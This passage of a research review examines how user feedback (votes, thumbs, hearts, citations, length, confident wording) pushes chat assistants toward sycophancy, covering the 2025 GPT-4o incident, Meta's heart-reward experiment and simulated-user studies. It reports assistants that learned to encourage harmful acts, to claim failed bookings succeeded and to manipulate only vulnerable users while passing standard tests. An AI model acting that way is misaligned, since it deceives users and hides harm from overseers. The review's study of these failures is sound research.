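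Those rates are too high to apply to chat in general. The sample included only conversations with at least a second message, so it excluded everyone who asked one question and left. The LMSYS conversations also came from an earlier dataset whose compilers had picked out examples of feedback, so the true gap between the two collections may be wider.

Some complaints are about the reply, such as a request to label the y-axis of a plot, while others correct the user's own request, such as an explanation that "house" meant an apartment. To test how much the request mattered, Liu and colleagues scored prompts on seven qualities, such as being specific. Prompts that led to complaints in LMSYS averaged 0.23 out of 1, compared with 0.31 for randomly chosen prompts. There was no such difference in WildChat. Refusals explained little in either collection, because they made up less than 3% of replies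 whether users complained, praised or did neither.

Finding this feedback automatically is hard. Given whole conversations, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, correctly sorted messages into praise, complaint or neither only 55% of the time with an improved prompt, up from 30% with an earlier one.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to 20,000 prompts at a time, and trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate them. Some answers were to random prompts and some to prompts that had drawn a complaint. In a third set, GPT-4o-mini could read the complaint before answering. For comparison, they also used KTO, a method that makes praised replies more likely and criticized ones less likely, without using what the user said. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions,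 and on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. The scores for WildChat data were:

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers, random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers, prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
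| New answers written after reading the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Training on answers written with knowledge of the complaint gave the best scores on the short questions. On the harder ones, it did worse than training on new answers to random prompts, and for Vicuna it did worse than no training. With LMSYS data, the WildBench result was the same, and on MT-Bench using the complaints helped Vicuna but not Mistral. Much of the improvement over the untrained models came from imitating a stronger model, since random prompts were enough to produce it.

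Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following the request. This problem may be worse because people who write complete requests have less to add afterwards, so a collection of complaints probably contains too many incomplete requests. The lower prompt scores in LMSYS fit this explanation, but the scores in WildChat do not.

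### Two replies side by side

Sometimes an assistant shows two replies and asks the user which is better. This is the closest thing in chat to a ranked list, so the first or left-hand reply might benefit from its position, as the top search result does.

The order of the replies seems to have little or no effect on human voters. De Langis and colleagues randomized the order and found no significant preference for the first or second reply. With nearly 3,000 choices, they probably would have detected a preference of more than a few percentage points. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which also used random order, people chose the second reply almost exactly half the time. Language models judging the same pairs were more biased by order, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second reply over 60% of the time.

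Votes could split evenly even if some voters always favor the left and others always favor the right. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of evaluation in several languages, tested for this by repeating a tenth of its comparisons with the two options swapped. On average, human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time. The main contrary result is in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), where annotators favored the second reply by 5.1%. The reply they read last may have left more of an impression, but stronger models may also have written more of the second replies.

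Layout did affect how Chang and colleagues' participants read. They read the left reply faster than the right, and focused on the opening words of the right reply but slightly lower down in the left one. The researchers found no effect on choices, perhaps because they asked people to compare two texts and most looked at both. A user who is shown two replies in the middle of a task may read only one, find it adequate and pick it, and the studies of paid annotators can't rule that out.

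Developers can easily correct for any left-right bias by randomizing which side each model's reply appears on, so that neither model benefits on average. They can't shuffle the paragraphs within a reply, because later paragraphs depend on earlier ones. Measuring how an error's position affects approval would take an experiment that puts the same error in the first paragraph for some users and in the sixth for others.

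## Which features make a reply look better than it is?

Randomizing which side a reply appears on can't cancel the effect of its length, tone or wording, because these stay with the reply. The trust model from search can describe that effect if we redefine ε⁺ as the chance that a reader approves a right answer and ε⁻ as the chance that a reader approves a wrong one.

The gap between ε⁺ and ε⁻ determines how well approval indicates accuracy. If confident wording raises both by ten points, the gap stays the same, but confident answers still get ten points more approval, so training will make the assistant sound more confident whether or not it is right. If a feature raises only ε⁻, the gap narrows and the feedback becomes a poorer guide to accuracy. People who analyze votes usually can't tell these cases apart because they don't know which answers were right.

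### Confident wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using exam and trivia questions with known answers. They asked 301 people to read a language model's replies to 40 questions and estimate the probability that each answer was right. GPT‑3.5 and PaLM 2 answered the exam questions, and a version of GPT‑4o answered the trivia. The researchers deliberately included questions the models were unsure of, so the models got only 50% to 63% right.

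For 179 of the participants, the researchers changed the wording around the answer but not the answer itself. Each reply described the model as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and included a long explanation, a short one or none. Each question appeared about equally often in each of the nine versions, so the answers were equally accurate in all of them. The unsure versions sometimes added reasons for doubt, which changed the content, but the versions with no explanation differed only in their stated certainty.

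Participants believed an answer more with each step up in its stated certainty, for all three models. They also believed answers with a short explanation (typically 24 to 34 words) more than answers with none, and answers with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words) most of all.

Longer explanations raised belief in right and wrong answers about equally. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a participant gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. The figure was 54% for long explanations and 57% for replies with no explanation, and their statistical test favored no real difference between the two. Confident wording very likely also raised belief in right and wrong answers about equally, since participants could barely tell them apart.

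A separate group of participants, who saw the models' ordinary explanations, scored 59% to 60%. If they had been pressing a thumbs-up button, that score would correspond to approving right answers about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%, so they contained information about the models' reliability that readers could not get from the text.

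Confident wording can help users judge whether an answer is right. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the replies whose stated certainty matched the model's internal probability, participants' estimates of whether answers were correct became more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But user approval doesn't reward an assistant for matching the two, because users are more likely to believe a reply that includes "I am sure", whatever the question.

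However, the study measured whether participants believed a reply, not whether they liked it, and a reader might believe an answer and still find it useless. The participants also knew little about the exam subjects. They accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The shopkeeper would be harder to sway, having a calculator to work out 20% of $80.

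### Length and layout

Most of the evidence on length comes from votes on Chatbot Arena, where the two models being compared are unnamed. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and estimates the chance that A beats B as

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The strengths are the values that best fit all the votes. A model can therefore earn a high strength by being right or by writing in a style voters like.

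To separate these, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced what the group, which then ran the site, calls style control. It adds four features of the replies to the regression:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄)

The z terms measure how the two replies differ in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages, and the w terms measure how much each difference affects votes. For length, z starts as the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so replies of 500 and 520 tokens (pieces of words) differ by 0.02, while replies of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then rescales each feature so the w terms can be compared. Fitting all the terms together gives each model a new β, which estimates how it would do if its replies matched its opponents' in these four respects.

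The coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. Assuming the usual rescaling, in which one unit is one standard deviation, voters choose a reply that is one unit longer than an otherwise evenly matched one 56% of the time, and a reply with one unit more lists 51% of the time. Suppose voters choose a right reply over an equally long wrong one 60% of the time. That share falls to 54% if the wrong reply is one unit longer, and to 48% if it is two units longer.

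Small coefficients were enough to rearrange the table. These are some of the changes in rank, where several models can share a place:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT‑4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT‑4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok‑2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

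Controlling for formatting alone raised Claude 3 Opus eight places in the ranking, even though the formatting coefficients look negligible. They look small partly because formatted replies are often long, and the regression also included length. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so most of the apparent effect of lists alone was due to length.

The coefficient for length probably reflects more than style. LMSYS points out that a reply that reasons step by step is longer and also more often right. Refusals may matter too. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined the small model's contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that GPT-4o-mini tended to write in lists, but also that Claude tended to refuse requests. Refusals are usually short, so the regression partly attributes votes against them to length.

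Later data from other sites also show a preference for longer replies. The data company Scale AI asks people to compare two replies during ordinary chats. In its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), a reply 2,000 tokens (perhaps 1,500 words) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These figures don't adjust for which models wrote the longer replies. When Scale AI adjusted for this, voters still preferred longer and more heavily formatted text. OpenAI's o3, which often sent plain text where other models sent formatted text, rose from ninth to fifth in the rankings when the regression controlled for formatting alone.

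Scale AI's voters also preferred replies that took longer to load. The company suggests that people read a wait as a sign of careful thought. Something else associated with slow replies may explain the result, but if the wait itself causes the preference, it is a clear case of presentation bias, because a delay adds nothing to the text.

Position bias, which was missing among paid annotators, seems to return when a comparison interrupts a chat. Since March 2026, Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has turned one in ten of its ordinary chats into a comparison. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that these voters favored the left-hand reply and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. The preference for the left would make sense if some people in the middle of a task read only one reply. Arena now corrects for both effects by adding a term for each to the regression,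 as LMSYS did for style.

Users probably favor longer replies partly because they contain more useful material. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of regression on votes for assistants that search the web. Length had a coefficient of 0.334 overall but only 0.156 when the user was looking up a fact. This fits the explanation, since three more paragraphs are of little use to someone who wants a date but may well be needed in an analysis.

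For a more direct test, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) kept the material constant and had a language model rewrite replies to add one feature at a time: redundant phrases, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The study then rewrote the replies again without the feature, so that both versions carried any marks that rewriting leaves. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the five features, people slightly preferred the version with less of the feature (a correlation of −0.12).

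Lists were an exception. Reward models mostly chose the list, and they agreed with the human majority on about 85% of those pairs, so people must usually have chosen it too. In a sample of existing preference data, annotators chose the structured reply 65.5% of the time when only one reply had structure, and the reply with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. The replies in these pairs also differed in content. Lists make some answers easier to use, so preferring them isn't necessarily a mistake.

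The votes can't show whether length and layout help wrong answers more than right ones, because nobody checked the replies for accuracy. The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues is better evidence on length, and it suggests that longer replies raise both ε⁺ and ε⁻. In ordinary chat, readers who stop early also miss mistakes near the end of a long reply. There is no comparable experiment for layout. A list makes the same content more appealing, and false content can be put in a list as easily as true content, so lists probably raise both ε⁺ and ε⁻.

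### Citations

A citation helps a reader check a claim only if the reader opens the source. Otherwise, a citation to an irrelevant page looks the same as a citation to a good one.

Search Arena collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025 from users who compared replies by two anonymous models with web search. Replies with more citations won more often, with a regression coefficient of 0.209. To test whether it mattered if the citations supported the claims, Miroyan and colleagues took about 800 of the conversations and used a language model to split each reply into claims, fetch the page cited for each, and decide whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. They then added the three counts to the regression.

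Voters rewarded irrelevant citations, where the page did not back up the claim, about as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Contradicting citations had no significant effect, possibly because some voters noticed them or because the 800 conversations contained too few to measure their effect.

For some of the irrelevant citations, the source covered a related subject, or the reply's inference went slightly beyond it. Even a voter who opened the page might have accepted these. For others, the model had made up the connection to the source.

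These figures suggest that citations raise approval whether or not they support the claim. If so, ε⁻ rises along with ε⁺, because a false claim can have an irrelevant citation as easily as a true one. But the figures don't measure approval of wrong answers directly, since a claim with an irrelevant citation may still be true. The regression is also correlational. A reply with many cited claims probably makes more claims overall, and voters may have wanted the claims more than the links.

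The kind of source mattered less than the number of citations. With that number controlled, links to technical sites such as Stack Overflow (0.073), community blogs (0.061) and social media (0.057) were associated with slightly more votes, and links to Wikipedia with slightly fewer (−0.071). When the researchers read the rejected replies, they found Wikipedia articles that were too broad for the question or too old for a question about current events, so at least some voters were responding to the content. In one case, the user had asked about sports news, and the winning reply cited a news outlet with more recent information.

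Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in the ordinary Chatbot Arena, turning off the search version's citations so that they wouldn't sway the vote. The search version won 143 contests, lost 156 and tied 245. But it did significantly better on questions that called for looking up a fact, so search has real benefits that voters can detect without seeing a link.

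Corrections for style that work for one kind of assistant may not work for another. In August 2025, Arena's operators noticed that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, and they stopped applying style control to the search ranking by default while they studied the difference.

### Warmth, flattery and agreement

An assistant can have a pleasant manner, praise the user, or take the user's side. These often occur together, but the evidence suggests that people reward them very differently.

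Tone alone has a small effect on votes. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) used a language model to sort replies into five tones and added the tones to the style regression. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029 and a neutral one −0.026, compared with 0.238 for length. Emojis made almost no difference. In the raw votes, very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure isn't adjusted for reply length or model strength.

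A reply's tone can also be hard to separate from whether it corrects the user. LMArena's example of a very negative reply answers a question about when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The reply correctly says that this never happened, but rudely calls the question nonsense. If replies that contradict the user tend to be classified as negative, users' apparent dislike of negative tone is partly a dislike of being corrected.

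An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that fell when LMArena controlled for tone and style. LMArena had described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and the fall suggests that some of the customizing went into presentation.

People don't much prefer replies that flatter someone else. In each of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, one reply flattered the user for an opinion they had expressed, such as that modern art is lazy. Human judges chose that reply only about half the time, but they had not written the question, so the flattery was not directed at them.

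Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied people who had more at stake. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, they report that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and they describe three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. An earlier version with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments, with 1,604 participants, in detail.

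In the first of these, 804 people read about a conflict from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose conflicts in which the forum had ruled against the writer but GPT‑4o had taken the writer's side. Participants imagined being the writer and read a reply that either affirmed the writer's actions or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. The sycophantic model endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do.

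| Participants' ratings after sycophantic replies, compared with the other replies | Conflict from the forum | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The effects on behavior are limited to what participants said they intended to do, since nobody checked whether they later apologized. One possible reason for the effects on these intentions is that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view.

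The forum experiment comes close to measuring approval of a wrong answer. By the forum's verdict, the affirming reply was wrong and the other reply was right, but participants rated the wrong one higher. If a higher rating means more approval, ε⁻ for a reply that sides with the user was greater than ε⁺ for a reply that doesn't. A confident tone raises approval of both right and wrong answers and leaves right answers slightly ahead. In this experiment the wrong reply came out ahead, so a reward model trained on these ratings would learn to prefer it.

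A forum verdict is a weaker standard than an answer key. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their human responses probably reflect American norms. The participants' own conflicts in the second experiment had no verdict, so some participants may have been in the right, and the affirming model may have given them the better advice.

The comparison also can't show whether people were rewarding agreement or punishing criticism, because it included no neutral reply. Naveed and Fain's ratings suggest that people punish criticism, since objectivity lowered approval and extra sycophancy did not raise it. If that is the main effect, the problem is mostly a low ε⁺ for unwelcome truths. An assistant could then lose approval by becoming more honest, even if it had never flattered anyone.

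People in the forum experiment apparently responded to the endorsement itself rather than to a warm manner. Cheng and colleagues varied whether the replies sounded human or machine-like, and The Decoder reports that neither a neutral tone nor telling participants that the reply came from an AI made any difference.

Votes on Chatbot Arena also favor agreeable replies, but less strongly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that the winning reply was more agreeable than the losing one in 28% of pairs and less agreeable in 20%. The gap widened to 23 percentage points when the user had made an invalid moral claim.

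### Votes, ratings and ordinary use

Almost all these measurements come from people who were asked for a judgment. None of the experiments or regressions recorded copies, hearts or return visits, and Cheng and colleagues only asked people whether they would use the model again. The best evidence that presentation affects clicks still comes from bold type in search titles.

The coefficient of 0.249 for length describes choices between two replies on the same screen, where a reader can see that one is longer. It may not apply to a user with a single reply, who has nothing to compare it with and may find it too long. The effect might even reverse when copying counts as feedback, since someone who needs one sentence for an email can take it from a short reply as easily as from a padded one. The effect of agreement seems more likely to apply to single replies, because a user can notice that a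 reply takes their side without seeing another.

Arena has begun to collect some of the missing evidence. Its ranking of AI agents, which opened in June 2026, uses file downloads, retries and signs of disapproval as well as votes. Researchers could use those records to test whether people also download the files from the replies they vote for.

Until then, the last column of this table is an inference from votes, ratings and estimates. Here θ is again the chance of examination.

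| Feature | Measured effect | Type of feedback | Parameter it seems to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wording | Belief rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure" | Probability estimates | ε⁺ and ε⁻ both rise |
| Length | Belief rose, with no gain in telling right from wrong; coefficient 0.249 in chat and 0.334 in search | Probability estimates; votes | ε⁺ and ε⁻ both rise; θ falls for the later parts |
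| Lists, headings, bold type | Coefficients 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019; annotators chose structured replies 65.5% of the time | Votes; annotators' choices | ε⁺ and ε⁻ probably both rise |
| Slow loading | Slower replies won more often | Votes | Unclear; perhaps both ε⁺ and ε⁻ |
| Left-hand position in an interrupted chat | Left-hand replies won more often | Votes | Probably θ |
| Citations | Coefficient 0.29 if the source supported the claim, 0.27 if it was irrelevant | Votes | ε⁻ probably rises along with ε⁺ |
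| Positive tone | Coefficient 0.029 for very positive, −0.026 for neutral | Votes | Small effect; unclear which |
| Siding with the user | Quality ratings 9% higher, including where the forum had ruled against the user | Ratings | ε⁻ rises, or ε⁺ falls for replies that disagree |

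## Has training on user reactions made assistants more sycophantic?

In April 2025, ChatGPT became noticeably more sycophantic after an update that trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same update changed several other things, and OpenAI hasn't separated their effects in its accounts. Meta has run a controlled experiment on training with users' heart reactions, but measured the assistant's tone and helpfulness, not its sycophancy. Neither case alone settles the question, so simulations, theory and tests of open models matter too.

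### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT‑4o was then ChatGPT's default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested the few with the best intelligence and safety scores on some users. Employees called the best-performing version HH. Four of them said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which some expert testers found the model's behavior slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the model because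 the users who had tried it liked it.

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model.

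OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on May 2, it described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal, one of several changes that also included memory and fresher data. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

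Two changes can each pass a test alone but together make the flattering reply score higher. Suppose the primary reward scores the reply that corrects the shopkeeper's price 0.4 points above the flattering reply. Adding a thumbs reward that favors the flattering reply by 0.3 leaves the correction ahead by 0.1. Another change that favors the flattering reply by 0.15 would, on its own, leave the correction ahead by 0.25. With both changes in place, the flattering reply is ahead by 0.05.

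Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a blunter diagnosis from inside OpenAI, that the training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. OpenAI's staff had the models and the data, so their opinion deserves some credit. But neither of the company's statements includes a sycophancy score for HH, the version before it, or a version of HH without the thumbs reward.

The diagnosis is harder to accept as a full explanation because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included GG, the March version that OpenAI had just restored. If the thumbs reward was new in HH, something else must have made GG sycophantic. But the reward may not have been entirely new, because OpenAI's first statement describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models.

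The HH case is stronger evidence about how user reactions affect the choice of models than about how they affect training. Whatever made HH sycophantic, users' reactions didn't reveal the problem before release, and they helped HH beat competing models. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then evaluated it partly on the same kind of ratings, so the evaluation shared a bias with the training. The later complaints came from the most vocal users, and many others may have still liked HH.

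OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests, let behavior problems block a release even when A/B tests looked good, and weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Looking at satisfaction over a longer period may not help much if it is measured by return visits, because HH had also scored well on daily return visits. In October 2025, after a less validating model had replaced GPT‑4o, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

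### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues made the comparison missing from OpenAI's accounts. They trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, differing only in the weight on P[Love], their predictor of hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three also learned from a helpfulness reward based on expert annotators' choices (weight 0.7) and a safety reward (weight 0.3). Because hearts are rare, the researchers raised the share of hearted examples in P[Love]'s training data to 10%.

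They then assigned users to the three versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | About 1,000 | About 1,097 (up 9.7%) | About 1,280 (up 28%) |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

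The 28% increase is well established, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 37%. The 9.7% increase is much less certain, since its interval is about 1% to 19%.

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness score comes from a Bradley–Terry model, in which only differences between scores are meaningful. A difference of 0.25 implies that annotators would choose a typical reply from the version without hearts over one from the most heavily trained version about 56% of the time. For the version with a weight of 0.1, the figure is about 52%. The loss was therefore real but modest, at least as measured by the helpfulness reward model.

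The farewells are the clearest error. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often left one as they ended a chat. P[Love] therefore scored farewells highly, even though the word predicted when users would react rather than how good the reply was. One high-scoring reply told a user who had just said hello that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with retention, but an assistant that keeps saying goodbye may well reduce it.

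The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. These changes are not sycophancy in themselves, since a cheerful assistant can still tell a shopkeeper that the price is wrong. But P[Love] was weak at judging facts, so it would have done little to preserve such corrections. It also tended to penalize appropriate refusals, which users seldom reward.

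Meta has since described a product in which reactions play a smaller part. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model's main reward came from trained annotators, because user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. The team tried to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user continued the chat within ten minutes. It kept only the predictions of continued chats and thumbs up, and used them to select replies for the model to imitate. The team writes that how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning "remains an open research question".

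However, the annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and Meta tested new versions by how much people used them. The reward therefore still aimed largely at engagement, even though it came from annotators instead of users. Seven of the eight versions released between July 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement. Over the whole project, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. The drop in preachy replies may mean fewer needless lectures or fewer needed corrections, and Nie and colleagues did not report a measure of sycophancy that could show which.

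The team's one clear failure was version 12. A reward model fitted to user traffic scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but one fitted to internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Version 12 also used far more emojis. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that the model has learned to score well on the reward model instead of pleasing people.

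### Simulated users

Training an assistant on real people's approval of harmful advice would be expensive and hard to justify ethically. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users instead. They started with Llama‑3‑8B‑Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had language models play the users and give thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. After each round of conversations, they trained the assistant on this feedback with KTO, a method that learns from positive and negative ratings, and then collected new conversations with the updated version.

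In one of the four settings, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. In another, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing. The other two involved advice on whether to try something risky and questions about politics.

Within a few rounds, the assistant learned to encourage drug use and violence, to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and to agree with extreme political opinions. The researchers had designed the users to reward such replies, so this is not very surprising by itself, but it does show that the initial safety training was too weak to prevent it.

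When only 2% of the users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the assistant learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. An assistant that encouraged everybody would lose approval from the other 98%, but one that can tell the two groups apart gains approval from the 2% without losing any from the rest. The conversations contained hints about the user's character, such as gullibility or heavy dependence on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result also held when the hints didn't mention gullibility.

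Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the change. When 2% of users were open to manipulation, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. An ordinary A/B test would probably have missed it too, since the average user would still get good advice. The sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised in 2025 should therefore detect a model that flatters everybody, as HH did, more easily than one that flatters selectively.

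Two remedies only partly worked. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the total, hardly reduced the harmful behavior in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, though, the assistant stopped lying about its bookings and started talking users out of traveling instead.

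These were small models from 2024, in conversations of one or two exchanges, though the researchers found similar behavior in models of up to 27 billion parameters. The simulation doesn't measure how many real users reward harmful replies. But the average user's experience is a poor guide to the danger, because training can produce harmful replies even when only a few users can be manipulated, as long as the model has some way to recognize them.

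### How training amplifies a small preference for agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model agree more with false beliefs. Every possible reply to the shopkeeper's question either agrees that the price returns to $100 or corrects that belief, and p is the share of replies that agree before training.

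Let b be 1/β, where β is again the weight of the penalty for straying from the original assistant π₀. A larger b therefore means stronger optimization. If training reaches the exact maximum, the new probability of each reply is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(b · r(x, y)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of every reply by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

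Now let m₁ be the average of that factor over the agreeing replies and m₀ its average over the correcting ones. The new share of agreeing replies is p·m₁ divided by p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀, and this denominator is Z. Subtracting the old share gives

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Agreement therefore rises when m₁ is larger than m₀ and falls when m₁ is smaller. Because of the factor p(1 − p), training can only amplify a tendency the model already has. If the model never agrees with the mistake, p is 0 and training doesn't change it.

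If the model starts out agreeing with the shopkeeper 20% of the time, and every agreeing reply scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one, agreement rises to 29% when the optimization strength b is 1 and to 65% when b is 4. A model that starts at 1% reaches only about 7% when b is 4.

Under weak optimization, only average rewards matter, so agreement rises if agreeing replies score higher on average. Under strong optimization, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, scores 3. Corrections have the higher average, and with the optimization strength b at 0.5, agreement falls from 20% to 17%. With b at 2, it rises to 58%, because the model has learned to produce the charming reply. So a short or cautious training run can look safe when a longer one would not be.

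The reward gap must come from the people who supplied the preferences. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two replies' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that people choose one over the other. With unlimited data and a model that fits the choices, the average reward gap equals the average of these log-odds over all pairs where one reply agrees and the other corrects. A gap of 0.5 means that people choose the agreeing reply 62% of the time. In the example, that fairly mild preference was enough to raise agreement from 20% to 65%.

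Log-odds give strong preferences extra weight, so the gap can go against agreement even when a majority of choices favor it. If people choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs but only 1% in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative and weak optimization will reduce agreement. The result still holds when the reward model fits the choices imperfectly, as long as the bias is large enough compared with the error.

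To find out how often reward models favor agreement over correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion, or had the user object to the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then sampled several ordinary replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score, which is also how Han and colleagues selected replies for training. As the number of samples grew, agreement rose on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

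Reward models scored the correction higher on most questions, and optimizing against them doesn't always increase sycophancy. The proof also assumes perfect optimization, which real training only approximates. But its first half holds for any source of reward, so it applies to a model that predicts thumbs or heart reactions as well as to one fitted to annotators' choices.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop the amplification. Developers would subtract a penalty of ln(m₁/m₀)/b from the reward for replies that agree with a false belief. In the example, the penalty is 0.5 and would bring agreement back to 20%. To apply it, developers would need to detect both that a reply agrees with the user and that the user is wrong. The penalty would also leave in place any sycophancy the model had before training on the reward.

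### Training for warmth

At Meta, training an assistant on users' heart reactions made its tone more positive. If a warmer tone itself makes a model less accurate, users could make an assistant more sycophantic without ever rewarding a false statement.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the assistant's side of 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content the same, and trained five models, including GPT‑4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. The warm models' error rates on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The difference grew to 11 points when the user also stated a false belief, and to nearly 12 points when the user said they were sad.

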